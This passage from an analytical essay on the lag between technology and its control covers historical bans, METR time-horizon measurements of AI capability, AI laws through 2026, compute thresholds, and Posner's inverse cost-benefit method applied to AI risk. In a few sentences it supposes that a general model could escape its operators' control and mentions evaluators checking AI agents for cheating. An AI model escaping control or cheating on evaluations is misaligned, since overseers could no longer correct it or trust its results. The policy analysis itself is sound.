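In all four cases, few people had to agree, and they could keep most of what they wanted. Researchers continued to splice genes, for example, and Du Pont still sold coolants. A substitute in this sense can be a slightly restricted version of the same activity as well as a different product, which is why the table includes the fourteen-day rule.

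The visibility of a banned activity mattered most when someone violated the ban. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that a banned CFC was again entering the atmosphere, and they traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable way to detect violations, and the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in breach of it for nearly twenty years.

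No single condition is enough. Only a few countries could build nuclear weapons in 1945, yet for decades they did not restrain themselves. One company dominated the sale of lead additives, and engineers already knew that alcohol reduced knocking, but leaded petrol lasted because the company also paid for most of the research on its safety. Eight cases are too few to work out how much each of the five conditions contributes. Scharre and Lamberth, who surveyed attempts at arms control from ancient times onward, consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it. Their view fits lasers and nuclear weapons well.

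### Which risks societies manage well

Parson considers what people know about technological risks and what they can do about them. He thinks societies have managed three kinds fairly well, the largest being risks from new technologies that do harm in familiar ways.

Engineers cannot precisely calculate the danger of some technologies, including nuclear power and civil aviation, so they build precaution into the equipment, training and daily routine. This works because there are few facilities, competent organizations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. Parson defends nuclear power's record by citing an estimate that Chernobyl, the worst accident, will eventually kill about 4,000 people through cancer, whereas pollution from American coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. By those figures, replacing American coal plants with Soviet reactors would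 save lives even if there were three Chernobyls a year. The cancer estimate is disputed, and Parson accepts that a few decades without a worse accident may be too short a test.

Parson's remaining example of success is the control of risks that arise in research itself, as with recombinant DNA and, later, experiments to make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. People know very little about such risks in advance, but researchers form a small community and usually depend on public money, so a funder can make them stop.

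Societies have done worse when a technology caused harm through a mechanism that nobody had recognized, as with smog from car exhausts, acid rain and ozone loss. Scientists honestly disagreed at first, companies with something to lose joined the dispute, and regulators often lacked the legal powers they needed. Yet ozone loss, one of Parson's hard cases, was also controlled in time, which suggests that control in such cases is slow and bitterly disputed but possible.

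Risks that depend on how people respond to a technology are also hard to control. People with more efficient cars drive more, which cancels up to a third of the fuel savings, and smartphones affect road safety mainly through how drivers use them. Parson's last difficult group is weakly defined technologies, such as AI. A rule that covers whatever goes by the technology's name will restrict harmless work and miss some harmful work.

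### Where advanced AI falls

Training the largest AI models is about as concentrated as making CFCs was, because it takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and only a handful of companies can afford it. But anyone with an internet connection can use the models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, other people can copy and alter the model indefinitely, and nobody can recall the copies. As training methods improve, a model with a given ability also takes fewer chips to train, so more people can train one each year.

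A large data centre is hard to hide because of its building and power lines, but outsiders can't see what it is computing, just as an inspector outside a vaccine factory can't tell what is growing in the tanks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would deal with this by putting AI chips and the capacity to make them under international supervision. It cites the laser protocol as a precedent for stopping a weapon before it exists. The precedent is real but not very encouraging. The laser ban could do without inspectors because few armies badly wanted the weapon, but so many governments and companies want AI that a treaty on it would need inspectors.

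Substitutes exist for some purposes. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't need to plan or act by itself, and many customers would manage well with last year's general model. But the most capable systems sell because they can do almost anything, and a government that fears a rival will not regard a weaker model as a substitute. Scharre and Lamberth compare giving up all military AI to giving up industrialization in the late nineteenth century. They think bans on particular military uses are more realistic, since states sometimes managed to ban particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets. Such bans would not deal with a general model that escaped its operators' control.

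AI researchers tried the Asilomar method at Asilomar itself in January 2017, when a conference agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI, but no funder with the power that the NIH had in 1976 backed them. Berg doubted that his model would work where economic interests were strong, and he noted that the scientists of 1975 had settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He also thought the public trusted those scientists because the warning came from the people doing the work. People who work on AI have also warned about it, but unlike the scientists who gave the warning in 1974, they have not stopped the work they warned about.

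Parson's categories also give a mixed result for AI. The leading AI developers are few and technically competent, so they could build in layers of precaution as nuclear operators do. But nuclear and aviation safety came from years of learning from small failures in standard designs, and AI developers replace their models so often that the lessons of one may not apply to the next. Some of the danger arises in research, before a company releases anything, which would be reassuring if public agencies paid for the research. AI is also loosely defined, and its effects depend heavily on how people use it. Rules could instead be based on chips or the size of a training run, which are easier to define, but neither directly measures danger.

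### How far the claim holds

Control often comes late, but how often depends on the field. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control between states "the exception rather than the rule", while Parson thinks industrial democracies have dealt with most familiar pollutants. Posner is therefore describing a frequent pattern that is stronger for weapons than for pollution. It is not a law, because Asilomar and Montreal are exceptions to it.

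Posner also says that the gap is growing, and Parson gives a better reason to believe this than Posner does. Parson expects more of the difficult kinds of risk because human activity is putting pressure on natural processes that scientists have not fully explored, and because fields such as AI and synthetic biology create very general abilities. If he is right, control could arrive too late more often, but this is a forecast that eight cases can't confirm. The early successes are a reason to control advanced AI during training, while there are still few actors and before a model's weights are public.

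## AI rules and AI capabilities since 2021

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the first broad law on artificial intelligence. At the time, GPT-3, the best-known language model, had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person about nine seconds. By November 2026 the best public models had an even chance at tasks that take a person a working week, while the European law's duties for high-risk systems would not take effect for more than another year. Task lengths and legal deadlines are very different things, so judging whether the law is falling behind takes some care, even though the comparison seems to prove Posner right.

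### Measuring what AI can do

Both task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It rates each model by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks the model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

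p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The model has an even chance of success on average across tasks of that length, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

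Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and the growth seems to be speeding up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023. By then the newest models could do nearly all of the tasks, so METR added much longer ones for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 110 days. A forty-hour week is 16,000 times GPT-3's horizon of nine seconds, or about fourteen doublings.

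Progress has also sped up on a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to models that reason step by step and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

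The public models may even understate the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR investigation inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the change. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have missed this. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's evidence.

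The trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. Before METR added the longer tasks, it considered any result above 16 hours unreliable, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. However, doublings are not necessarily equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models went from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

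METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a computer can usually score them. METR (2026) notes that most jobs lasting months require people to work together, which none of its tasks did at the time. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

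Time horizons do not measure danger either, but unlike Posner's count of American scientists, they at least track what the research produces.

### The rules

The table lists the longest horizons beside the main rules. Most of the figures for December 2024 to February 2026 come from the newsletter Understanding AI. They are approximate, and METR changed its tasks during the period.

| Year | Longest time horizon | Rules |
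|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 seconds (GPT-3) | The Commission proposes the EU AI Act |
| 2023 | 5 minutes (GPT-4) | Chinese measures take effect; President Biden signs an AI order |
| 2024 | 40 minutes (o1, December) | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 2025 | 6 hours (GPT-5.2, December) | President Trump revokes the Biden order; EU duties for general-purpose models begin; California enacts SB 53 |
| 2026 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February), then a working week (GPT-6 Astra) | SB 53 takes effect; the US government makes Anthropic withdraw two models; the EU postpones its high-risk duties and bans "nudification" apps |

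The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mostly by its use. It banned a few practices, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and left nearly all other uses unregulated. That approach did not suit a model that customers could use for almost anything. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, on 30 November 2022, and European lawmakers spent much of 2023 arguing over new rules for general-purpose models. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026.

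ChatGPT made the draft of the European Union's AI Act obsolete before it became law, much as Marchant and others who write about the pacing problem would expect. But the slow process also helped, because lawmakers were still debating the act and could add to the draft to deal with ChatGPT. If the EU had passed the act in 2022, they would have had to reopen a finished law.

The EU's high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days before the deadline, moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest time horizon would grow about 22-fold during the first postponement, from a week of work to about five months. This growth matters less for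 a program that sorts job applications, because unfair treatment hurts an applicant as much whether the model is weak or strong. The duties for general-purpose models, which are more relevant to catastrophic risk, follow a separate timetable.

China acted much faster. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies that offer such services to the public must use lawful training data and keep out content the state considers subversive. If the service could sway public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government already censored the internet and had rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so it had officials and procedures ready. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that registration has become a licensing regime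 that gives the government a veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may generate.

Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of control. China adopted enforceable rules quickly, but much of what they restrict is speech. They also exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the public, so they would not cover a laboratory accident with an unreleased model.

The United States adopted a binding rule early and then dropped it. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of safety tests. The order was partly based on a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can revoke a predecessor's order much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

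Chesterman observed in 2025 that governments outside the European Union were wary of new AI laws, for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. American states have since been bolder than the federal government. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, to report serious incidents to the state, and not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill a year before signing SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

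New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law and says all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

These rules are binding, but they mostly require companies to describe what they are doing. Neither California nor New York requires developers to ask permission before training or releasing a model. California's highest fine is $1 million per violation, less than a third of what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Publicity could still have some effect, because customers, employees and courts may criticize a company that publishes a weak plan. Much depends on how officials apply the law, and Ziosi (2026) expects California's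 choices to matter in the rest of the country and abroad (*Trust but Verify*).

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing or preclearance requirement, as Al Habtoor Research Centre notes. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the order uses the word "voluntary" twice, first for this access and again for a clearinghouse where companies and the government would share information about software vulnerabilities.

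Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. Everyone probably lost access because a company with millions of online customers cannot easily tell which of them are foreign.

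Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI had confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations that federal officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to make it public. In November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

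This is the fastest control in any of the histories so far. The government acted within twelve days of Fable 5's release in June. The lag is longer if it is measured from when the capability first appeared. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published in December, dates an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to April and shows that its initial training had gone as far as Fable 5's by one standard measure. Two months is still very short compared with the decades that governments took to control lead or nuclear fallout.

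The Commerce Department could move quickly because it needed no new law. Congress had updated the department's export powers in 2018, mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how from rival countries, and had exempted most decisions under them from the usual public notice and from ordinary court review. Those exemptions help the department act quickly, but they also make its decisions hard to challenge. The episode supports the legal scholars who dispute that law lags behind technology, since an existing law covered the new product on the day it appeared.

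Just Security argues that the president needed an existing statute or a new act of Congress to create a licensing system lawfully, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt made without one. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded by the end of June that the order had become an involuntary approval regime anyway. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reached a similar conclusion. These positions are compatible because a court can stop an unlawful demand only if somebody sues, and a developer that will need officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason not to sue. Export controls also rest on a statute, so the hard legal question is how far the government can stretch them to keep a product from Americans.

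The secrecy is at least as serious a problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that officials were motivated less by fear of Fable 5 than by a desire to punish Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to military use of Claude. The article notes that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. The James Madison Institute fears that officials who can block a company's revenue will eventually ask for favours, including control over a model's output.

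Outsiders cannot check whether officials had a good reason to fear Fable 5, and they cannot rule out a grudge. Without published criteria, it is hard for anyone to judge whether the models were dangerous in the first place or had become safer by 1 July. The first binding rule came very early, but there is no public evidence that it worked.

The order could work only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights and runs the models on computers it controls, so it could switch off access in an afternoon.

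### The ban on "nudification" apps

These apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. DeepNude was the first to attract wide attention, in June 2019. Its maker took it down within days of the press coverage, but copies spread. In 2020 the security company Sensity reported that people had used a similar program on the messaging service Telegram to make fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

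The EU ban on such apps, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on 2 December 2026, seven years and five months after the reports on DeepNude. Lawmakers had an obvious chance to act earlier, when the Commission proposed the AI Act almost two years after those reports, but the draft would have required only that people label deepfakes.

This changed after a scandal around the New Year of 2026, when users of X had its chatbot, Grok, undress women and children in enormous numbers of pictures. Lawmakers added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which was already going through the European institutions. The ban came about eleven months after the scandal. Outrage led to a law quickly partly because lawmakers already had a bill at hand, as they had after the elixir deaths of 1937. The Omnibus also delayed many other protections for Europeans.

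The United States was a little faster in one respect. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images without consent and gave websites a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a complaint. Unlike the European law, it covers only the images and not the tool used to make them.

The ban should stay relevant as long as a sulphur limit would, because it is defined by a harm. It will still cover fake nudes even if image models change completely. Enforcement will be harder because some of the apps come from outside Europe and anyone can adapt an image model whose weights are public. It is too early for evidence that the ban works.

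### Compute thresholds

Rules for catastrophic risk have no such simple target, because a developer cannot know in advance whether its next model will, for example, help someone build a weapon. Lawmakers have mostly relied on compute thresholds, which apply duties to AI models trained with more than a stated number of calculations. A developer can estimate how many calculations a model will take before training begins, and small companies can easily tell that they are below the threshold.

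| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| Biden order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 | Report training plans and the results of safety tests |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's |

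The higher figure now fits frontier models badly. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, a compute-intensive stage of training. A reply in the thread suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. The California law may therefore cover those two but miss others that are nearly as capable.

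The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year, mainly because training methods improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that it falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year, but calculates an estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. If the compute needed falls by a factor of k each year, it takes log 10 / log k years to fall to a tenth.

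| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, within a few years a fixed threshold no longer covers the models it was meant to cover. The Biden order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year since, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations then needs about 3 × 10^24 today, which is below both the European and American thresholds.

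The threshold should rise as companies spend more on training if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day. It has to fall if the law is meant to cover every model that could do a certain kind of damage, because a model that can help make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. Posner is concerned with the damage, so for his purposes the threshold should fall.

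Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) summarizes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's argument that a threshold of 10^26 alone misses capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. He also thought the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though he admitted he does not have the competitors' figures.

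David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and so favour rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, is hard to reconcile with that figure for most Claude models, although other companies may well use more. The worry about small companies is reasonable but fairly easy to address, because California already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a lower compute threshold could keep that condition.

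A better objection to Anthropic's proposal is that it would not last. According to the table, a tenfold cut in the threshold would last between seven months and about two years. SB 53 took almost a year to go from a bill to a law in effect. At the faster rates, a legislature that started work on a lower threshold today would finish at about the time the new number became obsolete. The European law is better designed in this respect because the Commission can change the number without a new act. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to an individual model that falls below the threshold but seems capable enough to need them, though that helps only if officials know what the model can do.

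Replacing compute with another measure might not help for long. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into a useful assistant. Kaplan thinks loss is a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit. According to figures in 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A developer could also make its model's loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't choose models for their low loss.

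Falling compute requirements also cause problems for treaties. The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence would put AI chips under international supervision, an approach that depends on dangerous training needing many chips. backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough for such training, or may already be.

### How far AI has outpaced its rules

For narrow harms, the evidence supports the weakest reading of Posner's claim, that control comes late. Women and girls lived with nudification apps for more than seven years before the European Union banned them, and people whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan will wait until at least the end of 2027 for the act's full protection. These delays do considerable harm, but most of the victims can still benefit from a late law, and the ban suggests that legislators can respond within a year once a harm is obvious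 and easy to describe.

Catastrophic risks are a harder case, and whether regulation has kept pace with them depends on the unit of measurement. In calendar time, legislatures have not been especially slow. Developers of general-purpose models came under the EU duties 32 months after ChatGPT appeared and under California's after 37 months, whereas the United States took about fifty years to put a lasting limit on lead in petrol. The laws on AI give little support to the claim that governments now take longer to regulate new technology than they used to.

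The delay looks very different when measured by what the models can do. In METR's first estimates, the model behind the original ChatGPT had a time horizon of about 36 seconds. When SB 53 took effect, the best public model had a horizon of about six hours, roughly 600 times longer. Three years was a short delay by historical standards, but it was long enough that legislators ended up regulating a different kind of machine from the one that had worried them. The laws on AI thus support the stronger reading of the claim, that control falls further behind, with two reservations. Time horizons measure useful work rather than danger, and five years of evidence from a single technology can't establish that control falls further behind technology in general.

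There is little evidence for the strongest reading of Posner's claim, that control never catches up. Five years is too short to establish "never", and in June 2026 the American government took the world's most capable public model off the market in a day. A more worrying problem is that so much of this control begins only when a model is released. According to 机器之心, only Anthropic's own staff could use its strongest model in November 2026, and that model scored further above the best released Claude than Fable 5.1 had scored above Fable 5. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks they find in using such models internally, but the developers write the summaries themselves, and the rule covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

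## Whether to act before the evidence is in

Much of the control over AI so far begins only when a company releases a model. To act sooner, a government has to judge dangers that nobody has measured, and Posner offers two ways to judge them. One is to work out the probability of disaster implied by what a government spends to prevent it. The other is to compare the cost of acting now with the cost of waiting until people know more.

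### Working out the odds from a budget

The expected cost of a disaster is its probability times the loss it would cause, or C = PL. When nobody knows the probability, Posner uses the government's spending on prevention as C and calculates P = C/L. A government that spends $1 billion to avert a loss of $100 billion is therefore treating the chance as 1 in 100. In his 2008 chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he calls this method inverse cost-benefit analysis and likens it to extracting a probability from an insurance premium. If independent estimates of the danger are much higher than this implied probability, society may be spending too little.

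Posner's main example is a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans. He values each life at $7 million, the figure implied if a person would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. The deaths would cost $700 trillion, which he raises to $1 quadrillion to allow for other damage. The federal government was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which equals the expected annual loss if the odds of an attack are 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner says he doesn't know the true odds, but he thinks this figure is too low.

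The method is most convincing for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate the odds independently. Posner considers a two-kilometre asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, at a cost of $3 quadrillion. NASA's spending of $4 million a year implies odds of 1 in 750 million, whereas Parson reports estimated odds of about 1 in 250,000. Even a generous allowance for error would not explain the difference.

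### The accelerator at Brookhaven

Posner did a full cost-benefit analysis of the particle accelerator. The machine cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, over a planned ten-year life. His "wild guess" was that the research was worth $250 million a year. He priced human extinction at $600 trillion and put the chance of a strangelet disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, which adds an expected loss of $60 million a year. With that loss included, the accelerator costs more than it is worth.

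The table shows the yearly benefits that the accelerator would need to break even at a discount rate of 3 percent.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Value of a life | Expected loss per year | Benefits needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | None | $200 million |
| 1 in 500 million | $50,000 | $1.2 million | $202 million |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $50,000 | $60 million | $260 million |
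| 1 in 10 million | $2 million | $2.4 billion | $2.6 billion |

Posner's guess that the research is worth $250 million a year falls in the narrow range where his estimate of the risk determines whether the machine is a good investment. If the research is worth less than $200 million a year, the machine is a bad investment even if it is perfectly safe. Posner suspects the research is worth less than that, because the experiments mainly satisfy physicists' curiosity about the early universe.

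Posner's price for extinction is also strange. He counts six billion deaths, doubles that number to allow for people who would never be born, and values each life at only $50,000. He argues for a value this low when the chance of death is less than one in a million, but Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive. If each life is valued at $2 million, as Posner does for the smaller asteroid, the expected loss is forty times larger and far exceeds any plausible benefit. Parson concludes that people will mostly use numbers this easy to change to justify decisions they have already made on other grounds.

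Physicists objected to the probability itself. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, explains how an estimated 1 in 5 million chance per year that an accelerator destroys the earth differs from the odds in a lottery. Somebody eventually wins a lottery, but an accelerator might never destroy the earth, however long it ran. The estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the laws of nature allow strangelets to form, survive and grow. If they don't, more years of experiments add no such risk.

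Much of the uncertainty about advanced AI is of this kind. People disagree about whether highly capable systems tend to escape human control, so an average estimate of 5 percent may combine some people's belief that the danger is tiny with others' belief that it is very large. Research could show which group is right. Physicists already had some natural evidence, because cosmic rays have struck the moon for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no comparable evidence for AI. Even the physicists' argument had a gap, since a strangelet made on the moon's surface might break up in another collision before it could grow.

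### Totals, margins and missing budgets

Posner warns that his method gives only "a clue", because it compares totals. If the $2 billion spent on biodefence cut the yearly odds of an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the remaining expected loss would still be $100 billion a year, but more money might not reduce it at all. Extra spending could even increase the danger, because each new biodefence worker is another person who knows how to handle deadly germs.

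Parson shows how much this matters. Suppose that spending E lowers the probability according to P(E) = kE^(-a). The exponent a measures how well the money works, so that 1 percent more spending lowers the probability by about a percent. Society wants the smallest possible sum of spending and expected loss, E + P(E)L. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − aP(E)L/E = 0, and therefore E/L = aP.

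Posner's rule, E/L = P, infers the probability of a catastrophe (P) from the amount spent to prevent it (E) and the loss it would cause (L). The rule is right only when a, the fraction of the risk that the spending would remove, equals 1. If a is 0.1, then spending that implies odds of 1 in 500,000 is exactly right when the true odds are 1 in 50,000. If nothing can reduce a danger, the best amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible it is.

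Posner's conclusion about bioterrorism still holds up fairly well after this correction. Parson guesses that the yearly odds of a catastrophic attack are between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Even at the lower end, $2 billion would be enough only if a were 0.02 or less, that is, if doubling the budget reduced the danger by little more than 1 percent. But the calculation doesn't show what a government should buy. Parson points out that the main choices about bioterrorism concern police powers and limits on research, which have no obvious price.

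The journalist Ronald Bailey heard Posner present these figures and objected that Posner had counted too little of the spending. In Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Bailey adds intelligence and military work against terrorists, medical research on natural diseases, and communications that can warn people of an attack. He guesses that the total implies odds of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For a loss of $1 quadrillion, that would mean spending $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The United States then spent less than $1 trillion a year on its entire military, so his range is probably too generous. Some of the spending he counts also makes the threat worse, because biologists who study natural diseases develop techniques that a terrorist could use.

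Bailey's objection is stronger against Posner's figures for abrupt climate change. Posner compared $1.7 billion in research spending with a loss of $66.6 trillion and printed the implied odds as 1 in 388,000, a figure Bailey repeated. Parson found a tenfold error in Posner's division and corrected the odds to about 1 in 39,000. Parson then added roughly $3 billion for energy technology, which Posner had left out, and assumed that the disaster would come some decades later. These changes brought the implied odds to about 1 in 10,000, close enough to the available expert estimates that the spending might have been about right.

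### The calculation for AI

Nobody publishes a complete figure for spending on AI safety. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of the main donors, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. They exclude spending by governments and AI companies. An earlier tally, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, estimated that four companies' safety teams cost about $32 million a year in 2023. The companies have grown so much since then that this figure is little use for 2026.

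*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If we assume a period of fifty years and spread the 5 percent evenly over it, the risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Jones uses a more cautious 1 percent over twenty years, or about 1 in 2,000 a year. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion.

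| Spending | Odds it implies per year | Forecast odds per year | Forecast divided by implied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion (2026) | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,900 |
| $550 million (2025) | 1 in 6.2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 6,200 |
| $1.8 billion | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 2,000 (Jones) | 940 |
| $18 billion | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 190 |
| $18 billion | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1.3 |

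Spending looks scandalously low in the first row but sensible in the last. The last row assumes that companies and governments bring the total to ten times what donors give, and that the true risk is 140 times lower than the researchers' median. The factor of 140 is the gap Clancy reported between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction from engineered pandemics. Nothing shows that the same factor applies to AI, but careful people who have debated each other do sometimes disagree this much.

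Disagreement also grows with the size of the disaster. The superforecasters in Clancy's source gave a median probability of 4 percent that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, and the experts gave 10.25 percent. The two groups' estimates differed about 20-fold for yearly deaths from such technology, and the gap was seven times wider than that for extinction. Posner's method therefore depends on good independent estimates of the odds for the dangers where existing estimates are worst.

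Jones deals with Parson's objection by asking what an extra dollar achieves. If s is the share of income worth spending, his condition is

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × (value of remaining life ÷ a year's consumption).

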